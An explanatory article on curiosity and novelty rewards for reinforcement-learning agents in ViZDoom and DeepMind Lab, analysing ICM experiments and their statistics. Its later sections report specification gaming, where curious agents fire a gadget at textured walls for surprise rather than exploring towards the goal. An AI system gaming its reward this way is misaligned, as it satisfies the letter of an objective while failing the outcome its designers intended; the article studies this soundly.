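# Novelty rewards and specification gaming in first-person 3D environments

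## What are these environments, and why are agents in them paid for novelty?

A first-person 3D environment is a video-game world in which a computer program, called an agent, controls a character and receives the same picture a human player would see. Machine learning researchers use these worlds to study agents that learn by trial and error. In a large maze, the task reward, or score for doing what the designer wants, often comes too rarely for an agent to learn from it. Many researchers therefore add a novelty bonus, a second reward for encountering something new. This bonus can encourage behavior that doesn't help with the task. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) gave agents a bonus for surprise in randomly generated mazes, and the agents learned to fire their weapon over and over instead of looking for the goal.

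### Learning from reward

These experiments belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, here the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent uses the observation to update its internal state before it picks again. The agent's policy is the rule that turns this state into an action. In a first-person game, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts the network. Play is divided into episodes, which end when the agent reaches the goal, dies or runs out of time.

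Along with each observation the agent gets a number, the reward. Training aims at the total over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes this total, the discounted return, as

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The effect is stronger than it looks. At γ = 0.99, a typical setting, a reward of 1 that lies 350 steps ahead adds only about 0.03 to the return.

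### ViZDoom and DeepMind Lab

*ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) turned the 1993 shooter Doom into a research platform. Agents that learn from images were then usually tested on Atari 2600 games. Kempka and colleagues objected that those games are two-dimensional and show the player's character from outside, whereas a mobile robot sees a three-dimensional world from its own position. A ViZDoom agent receives the pixels of the current frame and acts by pressing the game's buttons, such as move forward, turn left and attack. Doom normally runs at 35 frames a second, but in the platform's synchronous mode the engine waits for the agent's decision instead of keeping to that rate. A single processor core can then render nearly 7,000 small frames a second, which matters because agents need millions of frames to learn.

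A researcher creates a new task by writing a scenario, which defines the map, its rules, the conditions that end an episode, and the rewards. Kempka and colleagues chose Doom partly because its players had already written visual map editors.

The AI company DeepMind released DeepMind Lab in December of the same year, having built it on the engine of another shooter, Quake III Arena (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016, *DeepMind Lab*). Here too the agent gets pixels and a reward, and optionally depth and velocity readings. *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes the agent's body as a floating orb with a swivelling camera. The agent can move forwards, backwards and sideways, crouch, jump, look in any direction, and, in levels with opponents, tag them with a laser-like gadget. The example levels cover fruit gathering, mazes with a fixed layout, mazes newly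 generated for each episode, and laser tag. In the generated mazes, the best policy is to explore first and then return to the goal as many times as possible in the three minutes allowed. Users can also easily build a maze by hand in a plain text file, where an asterisk stands for a piece of wall, P for a starting point, and H and I for doors.

Researchers usually reduce the many possible actions to a short list. For DeepMind Lab, Savinov and colleagues used the same nine as earlier work: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right, sidestep left, sidestep right, move forward while turning left, move forward while turning right, and fire. They kept the fire action even in mazes where only reaching the goal earned task reward.

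Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018) report in *ViZDoom Competitions* that ViZDoom runs at 2,500 frames a second at a resolution of 320 × 240, compared with 100 for DeepMind Lab on an ordinary processor and 800 on a graphics card. They concede that levels with a lot of randomised geometry take more work in ViZDoom. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the platform, refers users who want generated mazes to two add-ons, NavDoom and MazeExplorer. The best-known ViZDoom maze has one fixed map, so an agent can succeed by memorising a route. In DeepMind Lab, Savinov and colleagues trained agents on hundreds of mazes and tested them on hundreds of others, which is a much better check on whether an agent has learned to explore.

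Both platforms have been used for much more than mazes. Wydmuch and colleagues ran two competitions in which bots fought each other in Doom using only the screen's pixels as input. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network for many kinds of task, which DeepMind's researchers trained partly on data from 254 DeepMind Lab levels. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) mentions that DeepMind Lab was also used to study how young children explore, and lists the platform as no longer actively maintained.

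### What the first-person view adds

An agent with a first-person view of a maze sees only what lies ahead, up to the nearest wall. Such an environment is called partially observable because a single observation does not determine the state of the world. Two corridors with the same wallpaper can look identical but require opposite turns, so a good policy may need memory. Kempka and colleagues provided some in their maze experiment by feeding the network the last four frames. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, added a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step. Savinov and colleagues did not use one because recurrent networks are harder to tune.

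The opposite problem also occurs, because an agent that stands still and turns gets a different image from the same place at every angle. The images that Savinov and colleagues used in DeepMind Lab were 84 pixels square in three colours, or 21,168 numbers each, and almost none will ever recur exactly. Every novelty bonus depends on some way of judging whether the agent has been somewhere before, which is trivial on a board but hard in a maze.

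How much the image changes is also a poor measure of how far the agent has travelled. If the field of view is 90 degrees wide, a quarter turn on the spot replaces the entire image. A step towards a wall enlarges the wall's image by the ratio of the old distance to the new one, so one step enlarges it by about 11 percent from ten steps away and doubles it from two steps away. An agent very close to a textured wall can therefore change most of what it sees by moving very little, and a bonus computed from images will register that change.

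### Sparse reward in My Way Home

A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. The standard example in ViZDoom is a scenario called My Way Home. The Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments* describes it as a series of connected rooms, each a different colour, plus a dead-end corridor. A green vest is always in the same room. The agent has three buttons (turn left, turn right, move forward) and 2,100 game ticks (one minute) to find it. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the vest, which ends the episode.

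Pathak and colleagues used this maze to test a novelty bonus at three levels of difficulty. Their map has nine rooms. In the "dense" version, the agent starts at random in one of 17 places, some of them close to the vest. In the "sparse" version, it always starts in a room about 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" version, about 350 steps away. The reward is +1 in all three versions, but an untrained agent will run into it less often when it starts farther away.

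An untrained policy almost never reaches the goal from the far rooms. It picks its actions more or less at random, so it turns left, then right, walks into walls and undoes its own progress. As a rough guide, the number of moves a random walker needs grows with the square of the distance. In these experiments each decision holds for four steps, so a 350-step route takes about 88 decisions. The square of 88 is roughly 7,700, and an episode allows only 525 decisions. Walls make the odds worse than this estimate suggests, because the walker also has to find the doorways.

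Until the agent reaches the vest, every episode ends with the same score, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one way of moving to another. Pathak and colleagues ran A3C, a widely used algorithm at the time, without any bonus, and it finished training with a success rate of zero from both the 270-step and 350-step rooms. For TRPO, another standard algorithm, they report a mean score of 26 percent from the 270-step room and a median of zero, so some runs succeeded by luck but the typical run learned nothing.

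The Farama Foundation's page also lists a penalty of 0.0001 per tick, which Pathak and colleagues and Savinov and colleagues leave out of their descriptions. The penalty doesn't affect the argument, because it totals 0.21 in every episode where the agent fails to reach the vest, whether the agent crossed eight rooms or spun on the spot.

### Adding a bonus

As one remedy, the designer can reward steps in the right direction, which is called reward shaping. Kempka and colleagues did this in a maze with an acid floor, where the agent scored a point for each tick it survived and lost 100 for dying. To speed up learning, they added 100 points for picking up a medical kit and subtracted 100 for picking up a vial of poison, but left these extras out of the final score. The agent learned to head for the kits and back out of dead ends, although it often stayed in one place, turning left and right.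 Shaping of this kind works only if the designer knows in advance which events lead towards success, and in My Way Home it would more or less mean telling the agent where the vest is.

A novelty bonus needs no such knowledge. The agent computes it from its own observations, and the learning algorithm then maximises the sum:

r = task reward + weight × bonus

The learning algorithm doesn't have to change. Savinov and colleagues trained the agent on the combined reward with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the usual choice in this line of work. They point out that the combined reward is dense where the task reward was sparse, so nearly every step gives the agent some information. The hope is that an agent looking for new sights will cross the maze and find the vest along the way, after which the task reward can guide its learning.

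Methods differ in what they count as new, and most of those used in 3D worlds belong to one of four families.

- Visit counts: the agent keeps a tally of how often it has met each observation and earns less each time, commonly one divided by the square root of the count, the version that *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses, so that the first meeting pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1.
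- Surprise: the bonus is the error in the agent's own prediction of what it will see next, which is the approach of Pathak and colleagues.
- Distance from memory: the agent stores observations from the current episode and earns a bonus when the present one lies many steps away from all of them, as Savinov and colleagues proposed.
- Learning progress: the bonus is the improvement in the agent's predictions, so that neither a familiar wall nor pure noise should pay for long.

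Any novelty bonus changes the problem the agent is solving. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task, and allows for a weight that shrinks during training. In My Way Home, even a small bonus can create this conflict. Suppose the weighted bonus averages 0.001 a step and never fades. Over a full episode it adds up to 2.1, about twice the reward for the vest, and picking up the vest forfeits the remaining bonus because it ends the episode. Discounting reduces the conflict, but at γ = 0.99 an endless bonus of 0.01 a step is already worth as much as a vest the agent can pick up immediately.

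An agent that collected the bonus and left the vest alone would do well on the reward as written. This is an example of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Their everyday example is a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies a classmate's answers, earning the marks without learning anything. Krakovna and colleagues trace such behaviour to a mistake in the specification rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, and they use "specification" broadly to include the main reward, any auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. By that definition, a novelty bonus is part of the specification too, even if its designer only wanted the agent to find the vest.

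## How is an agent paid for surprise, and why did it work in ViZDoom?

Rewarding an agent for surprise requires an extra network that learns alongside the policy. This network predicts what the agent will see next, and the bonus is the size of its error. The error is large in rooms the agent has seldom visited, because the network has had few examples to learn from, and it shrinks as the agent keeps coming back. An agent that maximises the error should therefore keep moving on to new rooms. However, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the error is also high wherever the environment has complex dynamics. Pathak and colleagues introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in 2017 to try to reward agents for finding unfamiliar places without also rewarding them for finding things that are merely hard to predict.

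### Why not predict the pixels?

Pathak and colleagues argue against rewarding an agent for errors in predicting the next image, because pixels are hard to predict and much of what changes in an image has nothing to do with the agent. Their example is a tree in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be in the next frame, so the error stays high for as long as the agent looks at the tree, and an agent rewarded for error has no reason to look away. Jürgen Schmidhuber had made the same point with a television showing static, and researchers now call any such source of persistent prediction error a noisy TV.

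Pathak and colleagues divide the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it doesn't control and that can't affect it (such as the leaves). They want the bonus to respond only to the first two kinds. Nobody labels these for the agent, so ICM has to learn features (a short list of numbers computed from the image) that exclude the third kind.

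### The two models

At each step of the game, ICM receives an observation, the action taken and the next observation. In the ViZDoom experiments, an observation is a stack of the last four frames, each shrunk to 42 × 42 grey pixels, for a total of 7,056 numbers. A small convolutional network, the encoder, reduces each observation s to 288 features, written φ(s).

The inverse model takes the features from before and after an action and outputs a probability for each action the agent might have taken. Its loss, L_I, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true action. With four actions, giving each a probability of 0.25 results in a loss of about 1.39, while giving the true action a probability of 1 results in a loss of 0. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to produce features that differ after a left turn and a right turn. The inverse model is used only to train the encoder,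 not to choose the agent's actions.

The forward model takes the features from before the action, together with the action itself, and predicts the features that will follow. Writing φ̂ for the prediction, its loss is

L_F = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next observation and the double bars with the square mean "square each difference and add them up". The bonus is the same quantity multiplied by a scaling factor η:

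bonus = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Suppose there were only two features and η were 1. The forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5), and the next observation has features (0.6, 0.2). The differences are 0.4 and −0.3, their squares are 0.16 and 0.09, and half the sum is 0.125, which is the agent's bonus for that step. If the agent comes back later and the model predicts (0.5, 0.3), the differences are 0.1 and −0.1, and the bonus drops to 0.01.

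All the networks train at the same time, on a single objective:

minimise −λ E[Σ r] + (1 − β) L_I + β L_F

Here E[Σ r] is the expected sum of task reward and bonus under the current policy. Pathak and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and β to 0.2, so the inverse loss counts four times as much as the forward loss. Dividing by λ gives the inverse and forward losses weights of 8 and 2, the values that Brunner, Fritsche and colleagues (2018) list for their run of ICM in *Using State Predictions for Value Regularization in Curiosity Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The bonus trains the policy to reach steps where the prediction error is large, and the forward model then trains on those steps, which makes the error smaller.

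However, the reward must not train the encoder. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020), a later method that reuses ICM's two models, explains that the agent could otherwise raise its own bonus by spreading its features further apart, without seeing anything new.

Accounts differ on whether the forward loss trains the encoder. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which treats ICM as the "canonical" way to learn features by guessing actions, describes an encoder that learns from the inverse loss alone. Raileanu and Rocktäschel write the forward loss as a function of the encoder's weights too, and Pathak and colleagues' formula can be read the same way. Either way, the inverse loss keeps the encoder from turning every image into the same 288 numbers. Doing so would make the forward model perfect and the bonus zero, but it would leave the inverse model with no information for guessing the action.

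### What the features should leave out

The movement of a leaf doesn't help predict whether the agent turned left or right, so predicting turns doesn't train the encoder to represent leaves. If the features omit leaves, the forward model never has to predict them, and the agent gets no reward for watching them. Pathak and colleagues expect the same for static, changes in lighting and moving objects that don't affect the agent.

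I̶t̶ is a good argument, but having no reason to keep something is weaker than having a reason to discard it.

The inverse loss is just as low if the 288 features also carry some static, provided they still reveal the action. This is why it matters whether the forward loss trains the encoder, a point on which accounts disagree. If it does, training discourages unpredictable features because they raise that loss, but otherwise nothing removes them. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) points to later methods that compare observations several steps apart and provably remove such distractors. This goes beyond ICM, which compares only consecutive observations.

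The features may also omit things that matter to the agent, such as an approaching car. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include the car, but it doesn't reveal which button the agent pressed, so it helps the inverse model no more than a leaf does. Burda and colleagues, a group that includes Pathak, later conceded that features learned this way may miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect. This limitation hardly matters in My Way Home, the ViZDoom maze with the green vest, because it has no opponents or traffic.

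### Three starting distances

Pathak and colleagues added ICM to A3C and trained it from the three kinds of start described earlier, at different distances from the vest. They ran each method three times and did not select the random seeds. They also tested plain A3C and a version of ICM that has no inverse model and predicts the next image directly. Comparing this version with the full ICM gives an idea of what the learned features contribute.

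| Agent | Random start | 270 steps away | 350 steps away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A3C, no bonus | learns more slowly than ICM | 0% | never succeeds |
| A3C, surprise in pixels | learns more slowly than ICM | learns about as fast as ICM | never succeeds |
| A3C, ICM | learns fastest | 100% | perfect score in 66% of runs |

The 66 percent figure means that two of three runs succeeded. This is weak evidence for the learned features, since the pixel version kept up with ICM from the 270-step room. If the two methods were equally good and two of the six runs from the farthest room happened to succeed, there would be a one in five chance that both were ICM runs.

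The pixel version's slower learning from random starts may be due to the variety of wall textures. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that starts somewhere different in each episode sees many different textures, which makes the images harder to predict. From a fixed start, it sees the same textures at the beginning of every episode.

It is much better established that ICM itself can solve the maze, because several groups have repeated the result. Savinov and colleagues replaced A3C with PPO, ran ICM three times from each kind of start, and got results in line with the original. Raileanu and Rocktäschel, using a third learning algorithm and five seeds, report a success rate of 100 percent after about 60 million frames. In their test, agents rewarded based on visit counts or for their error in predicting the output of a fixed random network failed to learn an effective policy in the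 same amount of training. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) also reports that ICM solved both sparse versions, again with five seeds.

Pathak and colleagues also compare ICM with VIME, a method that rewards the agent for gaining information about how the environment works. From the 270-step room, they report a mean score of 46.1 percent and a median of 27.1 for VIME with TRPO, against 100 percent on both measures for ICM. They did not run VIME themselves but took the VIME figures from concurrent work by Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine (2017), *EX2*. One version of *EX2* gives slightly lower scores of 44.3 percent for VIME and 25.0 for TRPO alone.

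The comparison is between different experimental setups. Fu and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and 32 × 32 colour images, and they started the agent in the room furthest from the vest, with eight rooms to cross. That start sounds closer to Pathak and colleagues' 350-step start than their 270-step one, and from 350 steps ICM succeeded in two runs out of three. Fu and colleagues' own bonus, which depends on how easily a classifier can tell a new observation from earlier ones, scored 78.8 percent in its better version, but Pathak and colleagues leave it out of their table.

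Pathak and colleagues also tested whether a meaningless bonus could get the agent out of its starting room, since any bonus gives the learning algorithm something to work with on every step. They replaced the output of ICM with random numbers from three kinds of distribution and tried a range of settings for each. None of these agents reached the vest from the 270-step room.

### Exploring without a task reward

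Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent in the same maze on the bonus alone. It learned to walk along corridors and between rooms, and it often crossed the whole map within the 2,100 steps of an episode, although the farthest rooms are more than 250 steps away by the best route. An agent acting at random often got stuck against a wall. To compare the two, they published only maps from three episodes of the trained agent and two of the random one, without average coverage, so it is hard to say how large the difference was.

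Pathak and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned anything beyond the layout of one maze. They trained it on the bonus alone in a second map with different textures, then moved it to My Way Home, with the vest 350 steps away and the task reward switched on. This agent learned faster, and ended with a higher reward, than an ICM agent that started from scratch in My Way Home with both rewards. The same procedure failed completely with the pixel version. These transfer results are better evidence for the learned features than the two successes in three runs, but the agent still needed further training in the new maze, and Pathak and colleagues did not report how well it explored there without any.

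A bonus that shrinks with familiarity can also run out too soon. Pathak and colleagues saw this in the side-scrolling game Super Mario Bros., where they trained an agent on the first level with the bonus alone. The agent covered an average distance of 319 in the third level without further training, but only 97 after more training there, again on the bonus alone. They suggest that the agent reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and learned to predict everything up to that point, which left it with almost no bonus, and its policy then slowly degenerated.

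### White noise on the screen

The tree in the breeze was a thought experiment. To test the idea in My Way Home, Pathak and colleagues replaced a fixed region covering 40 percent of the agent's image with white noise, and trained from the 270-step room. The pixel version, which had solved this maze without noise, did much worse, while ICM still succeeded. They report a perfect score for ICM in the text, but they write in the figure caption that it succeeds "most of the times", so at least some of the curves probably fell short of 100 percent.

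The noise hurts a bonus computed from pixels because it makes the prediction error vary at random. Forty percent of a 42 × 42 frame is about 706 pixels. If each takes a random brightness between 0 and 1, the best possible guess is always 0.5, and the squared errors add up to about 59 per frame, give or take 2. That variation of 2 is about as large as the error the model would make if its guess for every remaining pixel were off by 4 percent of the brightness range. A new room stands out only if it produces a bigger error than that.

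But this was an easy kind of noise in one respect, because it covered the same part of the image on every step, wherever the agent stood and whatever it did. Even an agent rewarded for pixel errors could not have got more reward from the noise by staying in a particular place or choosing a particular action. The test shows that ICM can navigate despite a distraction that is always present. It did not include a television that the agent could walk up to, or one that it could control with a remote.

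### Why the maze suited the method

Henaff and colleagues call ICM's success in this maze "unsurprising", because the maze is the same in every episode. The forward model can learn what lies behind each doorway, so its prediction error falls in familiar rooms and stays high in new ones. When each episode has a new maze, the model can't predict the view around the next corner, however long the agent has trained.

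Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the difference in MiniGrid, a set of simple two-dimensional grid worlds. They trained agents without task reward in mazes with ten rooms in a chain. The ICM agent got as far as the sixth room when the maze was fixed, but only as far as the second when a new maze was generated for each episode. After training, they also recorded the bonus for each type of action in smaller generated mazes. The average ICM bonus was 0.0055 for opening a door, 0.0056 for moving forward and 0.0052 for turning left or right. An agent could therefore receive nearly as much bonus by turning on the spot as by entering a new room.

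A fixed map doesn't guarantee success, though. Brunner and colleagues ran ICM in a fixed two-dimensional maze where the best route takes 50 steps, and it did not learn to reach the goal in the training they allowed. It did learn in ViZDoom, but the prediction error of an ICM variant they tested there hardly fell during training. This seems to contradict the idea that familiar rooms stop producing reward. One possible explanation is that the agent kept moving to places where the error was still high, so the average stayed up while the error in any given room fell. Another is that the policy and the forward model share an encoder in their variant, so the features the model has to predict keep changing. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

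The short list of actions also helped. In My Way Home, Pathak and colleagues' agent could only press three movement buttons or do nothing. Several other scenarios on the Farama Foundation's page have an attack button, but My Way Home doesn't. The agent could change what it saw only by walking or turning, so once it knew a room, it had to leave to find anything surprising. In DeepMind Lab, Savinov and colleagues left the fire button in, so an ICM agent could surprise itself by firing while staying in place.

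## What did the curious agent do when it could fire?

In DeepMind Lab, agents trained with the ICM bonus learned to fire their gadget until they ran out of ammunition. Savinov and colleagues noticed this in 2018 while comparing ICM with plain PPO and their own new bonus. They did not see it in ViZDoom, where their agent could only move.

### The mazes

The main level, which comes with DeepMind Lab, generates a new maze with new wall textures for every episode. The agent starts at a random place and has to find a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of +10 and moves the agent to another random place, from which it has to find the goal again. The level gives no other rewards. An episode lasts two minutes of game time, or 1,800 decisions, each held for four frames.

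Savinov and colleagues call this task Sparse. It turned out to be fairly easy because the agent and the goal sometimes start in the same room, so they made a harder version, Very Sparse, in which the two always start some distance apart. A third task, Sparse + Doors, uses another standard level, where doors make the routes longer.

Each agent, whatever its method, trained for 20 million decisions, which is about 11,000 episodes or 15 days of continuous play. Savinov and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and scored the agents on hundreds of mazes they had not trained on. They removed the on-screen display, so the agents saw the maze but no ammunition counter.

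In one respect, these tasks suit a novelty bonus better than My Way Home does. After reaching a goal in these mazes, the agent continues from a new place and can keep earning the bonus, whereas picking up the vest in My Way Home forfeits the remaining bonus.

Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, a post on Google's research blog, explain that the agent could fire because earlier work had equipped it with the firing gadget in every DeepMind Lab task. They note that an agent with no use for the gadget could ignore it. Savinov and colleagues add that they did not look for a set of actions that would break ICM.

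### Scores on the goal tasks

The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over the runs. The last row shows, for comparison, an agent that Savinov and colleagues call the Grid Oracle. It earns a bonus for every new cell it enters on a grid laid over the map. Computing that bonus requires the agent's true coordinates, which the other methods don't have.

| Agent | Sparse | Very Sparse | Sparse + Doors |
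| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no bonus | 27.0 ± 5.1 | 8.6 ± 4.3 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| PPO with ICM | 23.8 ± 2.8 | 11.2 ± 3.9 | 2.7 ± 0.2 |
| PPO with Grid Oracle | 56.7 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 29.4 ± 0.5 |

With each goal worth 10 points, plain PPO reached the goal 2.7 times per episode on Sparse, and ICM reached it 2.4 times. ICM did better on Very Sparse, with 1.12 goals per episode against 0.86 for plain PPO, so the bonus added about one goal every four episodes. With doors, plain PPO found a goal about once every seven episodes and ICM about once every four.

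These differences are small but probably not due to chance. With 30 runs per method, the gain of 2.6 points on Very Sparse is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gain with doors is far larger than chance would explain. The loss of 3.2 points on Sparse is about three standard errors, so the bonus probably hurt performance somewhat on the easy task.

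It's less clear that the novelty bonus produced the gains. PPO includes an entropy term, a small reward for keeping the choice of action random, and Savinov and colleagues tuned its strength separately for each method. They settled on 0.0011 for plain PPO and 0.0042 for PPO with ICM, nearly four times as much. Extra randomness alone may help an agent find a distant goal by chance. Running plain PPO at 0.0042 would separate the two effects, but they don't report such a run.

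ICM missed most of the available score. The Grid Oracle agent reached more than five goals per episode on Very Sparse, and the bonus proposed by Savinov and colleagues also did much better than ICM on both harder tasks.

### Firing until the ammunition ran out

Savinov and colleagues watched the trained agents play the two harder tasks and saw that the ICM agent had learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. Each time the agent chooses to fire, it gives up four frames of walking or turning, and the shots earn no reward in these levels.

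The paper doesn't give the agent's target, but the blog post does. In the post, Savinov and Lillicrap show a clip of an ICM agent in front of a yellow wall, with a bright white light sweeping across it. They explain that the agent keeps "tagging" the wall instead of exploring the maze because each shot yields a lot of surprise. They compare this behavior to procrastination, and to that of an agent that Burda and colleagues studied at about the same time, which kept changing the channel on a television in its maze.

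The ICM agent can't have spent all of every episode firing, because it reached more goals than plain PPO on these same tasks. Perhaps it fired for only part of the two minutes, or only in some of the mazes. Once the ammunition is gone, the agent can't shoot and has to get its surprise from something else. Savinov and colleagues don't report how many shots the agent had or what it did after the last one.

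### Without a task reward

An agent that hasn't yet found a goal learns from the bonus alone. To isolate this situation, Savinov and colleagues removed the goal reward from the Sparse level and measured coverage, the number of grid cells an agent entered in an episode. Each cell was 30 game units on a side.

Plain PPO covered 191 cells and PPO with ICM covered 72. The Grid Oracle agent, which is trained directly on the cell count, covered 796.

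Without a task reward or a bonus, plain PPO has nothing to learn from except the entropy term, so its policy stays random, as Savinov and colleagues point out about a similar test with a simulated ant. Its 191 cells are therefore roughly what an agent covers in two minutes by choosing among the nine actions at random. After 20 million decisions of training, the ICM agent covered only 38 percent as many. A few bad runs can't explain this result, because the standard deviation across ICM runs was only 2 cells.

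The ICM agent's coverage of the environment rose at the start of training, peaked and then fell. In the videos, firing was even more prominent than in the goal tasks. Savinov and colleagues conclude that ICM uses up its curiosity very quickly, and they worry about tasks where an agent would pass its peak before finding the first goal.

The agent may not have used up its bonus, though. Pathak and colleagues had seen that happen in Super Mario Bros., where the agent's policy then slowly degraded. If it had happened here, the entropy term would have been the main influence left on the policy, and coverage should have drifted back towards the 191 cells of a random agent. Coverage instead fell far below that, so the agent had probably found something nearby that still gave it a bonus.

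The early peak may also explain why the bonus could help on the harder goal tasks but reduce coverage here. An agent that explores well for a while may reach some goals in that time, and the task reward then gives it a reason to keep walking. Without the task reward, nothing counteracts the drift towards firing. This is only a guess, since Savinov and colleagues didn't track coverage and firing together in the goal tasks.

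### Taking the fire action away

Savinov and colleagues tested whether the fire action was the whole problem by repeating the experiment without it. The blog post omits this test.

| Agent, no task reward | Cells covered, all nine actions | Cells covered, fire removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no bonus | 191 ± 12 | 217 ± 19 |
| PPO with ICM | 72 ± 2 | 87 ± 3 |
| PPO with Grid Oracle | 796 ± 2 | 795 ± 3 |

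Removing the button barely helped ICM. Its coverage rose by 15 cells, but the random agent's rose by 26, so the gap between them widened from 119 cells to 130. ICM's coverage went from 38 to 40 percent of the random agent's.

The random agent's coverage rose because removing the fire action left it more time to move. It picks evenly among nine actions, so it had spent a ninth of its time firing. Without that action it makes 12.5 percent more moves, and its coverage rose by 13.6 percent. The Grid Oracle agent gained nothing, presumably because it had already learned not to fire.

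Savinov and colleagues hypothesize from the videos that the ICM agent without a weapon got stuck close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most and so tends to raise the prediction error. They didn't report how far the agents stayed from the walls, or whether the agents chose the more richly textured ones.

An ICM agent with a weapon fires it, but in the control, where the agent has no weapon, it still covers less than half as much ground as a random agent. So the fire action isn't necessary for the failure, although it may well be the easiest source of surprise when it is available. The control doesn't show that firing was harmless in the original runs, because its agent was trained from scratch and could have learned a different bad habit.

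The grid-maze experiment of Raileanu and Rocktäschel gives some independent support for this reading. Their ICM agent also had no weapon and explored poorly without a task reward, although it shared little with the agent in the no-fire control except the bonus and a maze that changed every episode. It got much further when the maze stayed fixed, so the changing mazes probably explain part of the poor coverage in DeepMind Lab too.

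Savinov and colleagues didn't run the converse test, which would give an ICM agent the attack button in a fixed ViZDoom maze. Their two platforms differ in whether the agent can fire, whether the map changes, and most of the bonus settings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the button.

### Videos instead of counts

The evidence for poor exploration is much stronger than the evidence for firing. A program computed the coverage figures from the agent's coordinates over 30 runs, and the gap between ICM and plain PPO is very large compared with the spread. Savinov and colleagues relied on watching videos to identify the firing, and they don't say how many of the 30 runs they watched. The project page, *episodic curiosity*, has one clip per method for each task.

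They also don't report how often the agent fired, which would have been easy to count. A count matters because every agent with the button fires sometimes. An agent that chose evenly among nine actions would fire about 200 times in an episode of 1,800 decisions. The claim must be that the ICM agent fired far more often than that, or in long bursts. The videos apparently made this obvious, and a clip of an agent shooting at a blank wall is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show whether the agent fired for a tenth of the episode or most of it.

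The paper and the blog post are not independent reports. Nikolay Savinov and Timothy Lillicrap, who wrote the post, also co-wrote the paper, and both texts describe the same experiments.

### A rival's version of ICM

Savinov and colleagues were proposing a competitor to ICM and wrote their own implementation of ICM, but nothing suggests they handicapped it on purpose. They tuned it and first checked it in My Way Home, where it matched the results Pathak and colleagues had published. *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019), which proposes another rival bonus, also reports that an ICM-type agent reached the vest from both distant starting rooms, although its performance sometimes dropped again during training.

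An implementation that passes a check in a fixed maze with no fire button could still do badly in generated mazes, where implementation details seem to matter a good deal. *RLeXplore* (2024), a software library of novelty bonuses, lists two results for ICM on 200 generated mazes from Procgen, a collection of simple two-dimensional games. After 25 million steps, an earlier implementation scored 2.5 and the library's own version scored 5.9. That difference is as large as most of the differences papers report between methods.

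The value of β, which sets the balance between ICM's forward and inverse losses, also differed between platforms. In ViZDoom, Savinov and colleagues kept the original value of 0.2, which weights the forward loss a quarter as heavily as the inverse loss. In DeepMind Lab they used 0.96, which weights it 24 times as heavily. The ICM agent that fired at walls therefore used a very different balance from the one Pathak and colleagues tested, and the ViZDoom check can't show whether 0.96 was a good choice.

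### The weight of the bonus

The bonus also counted for much more in DeepMind Lab. Savinov and colleagues multiplied it by 0.01 in ViZDoom and by 0.55 in DeepMind Lab. They also scaled the task reward, so the vest was worth 5 and a goal in DeepMind Lab was worth 10. An agent in ViZDoom therefore needed a total prediction error of 500 for its bonus to match the reward for the vest. In DeepMind Lab it needed only about 18 to match the reward for a goal, an average of 0.01 per decision over an episode. The units aren't quite comparable, since the two agents learned different features, but a factor of 27 is a large difference.

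Savinov and colleagues chose the value of 0.55 by tuning on a single task, Sparse. They compared candidate settings by mean final score over 10 training runs, using mazes separate from the training and test mazes, and reused the best setting everywhere else. They chose Sparse because every method works reasonably well there, and they argue that tuning a method on a task where it fails would be unfair. That rule is sensible, but it meant tuning the weight on the one goal task where the bonus turned out not to help.

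The chosen setting for PPO with ICM scored 23.8 on Sparse, which is oddly low. With a weight close to zero, PPO with ICM is nearly the same as plain PPO, so a thorough search should have found a setting that scores about 27. Either the search didn't include weights that small, or the scores were too noisy to identify the best one. Noise is plausible, because plain PPO's standard deviation of 5.1 on this task gives a mean of 10 runs a standard error of about 1.6. A smaller weight might have produced a better ICM agent, and perhaps one that fired less on the goal tasks.

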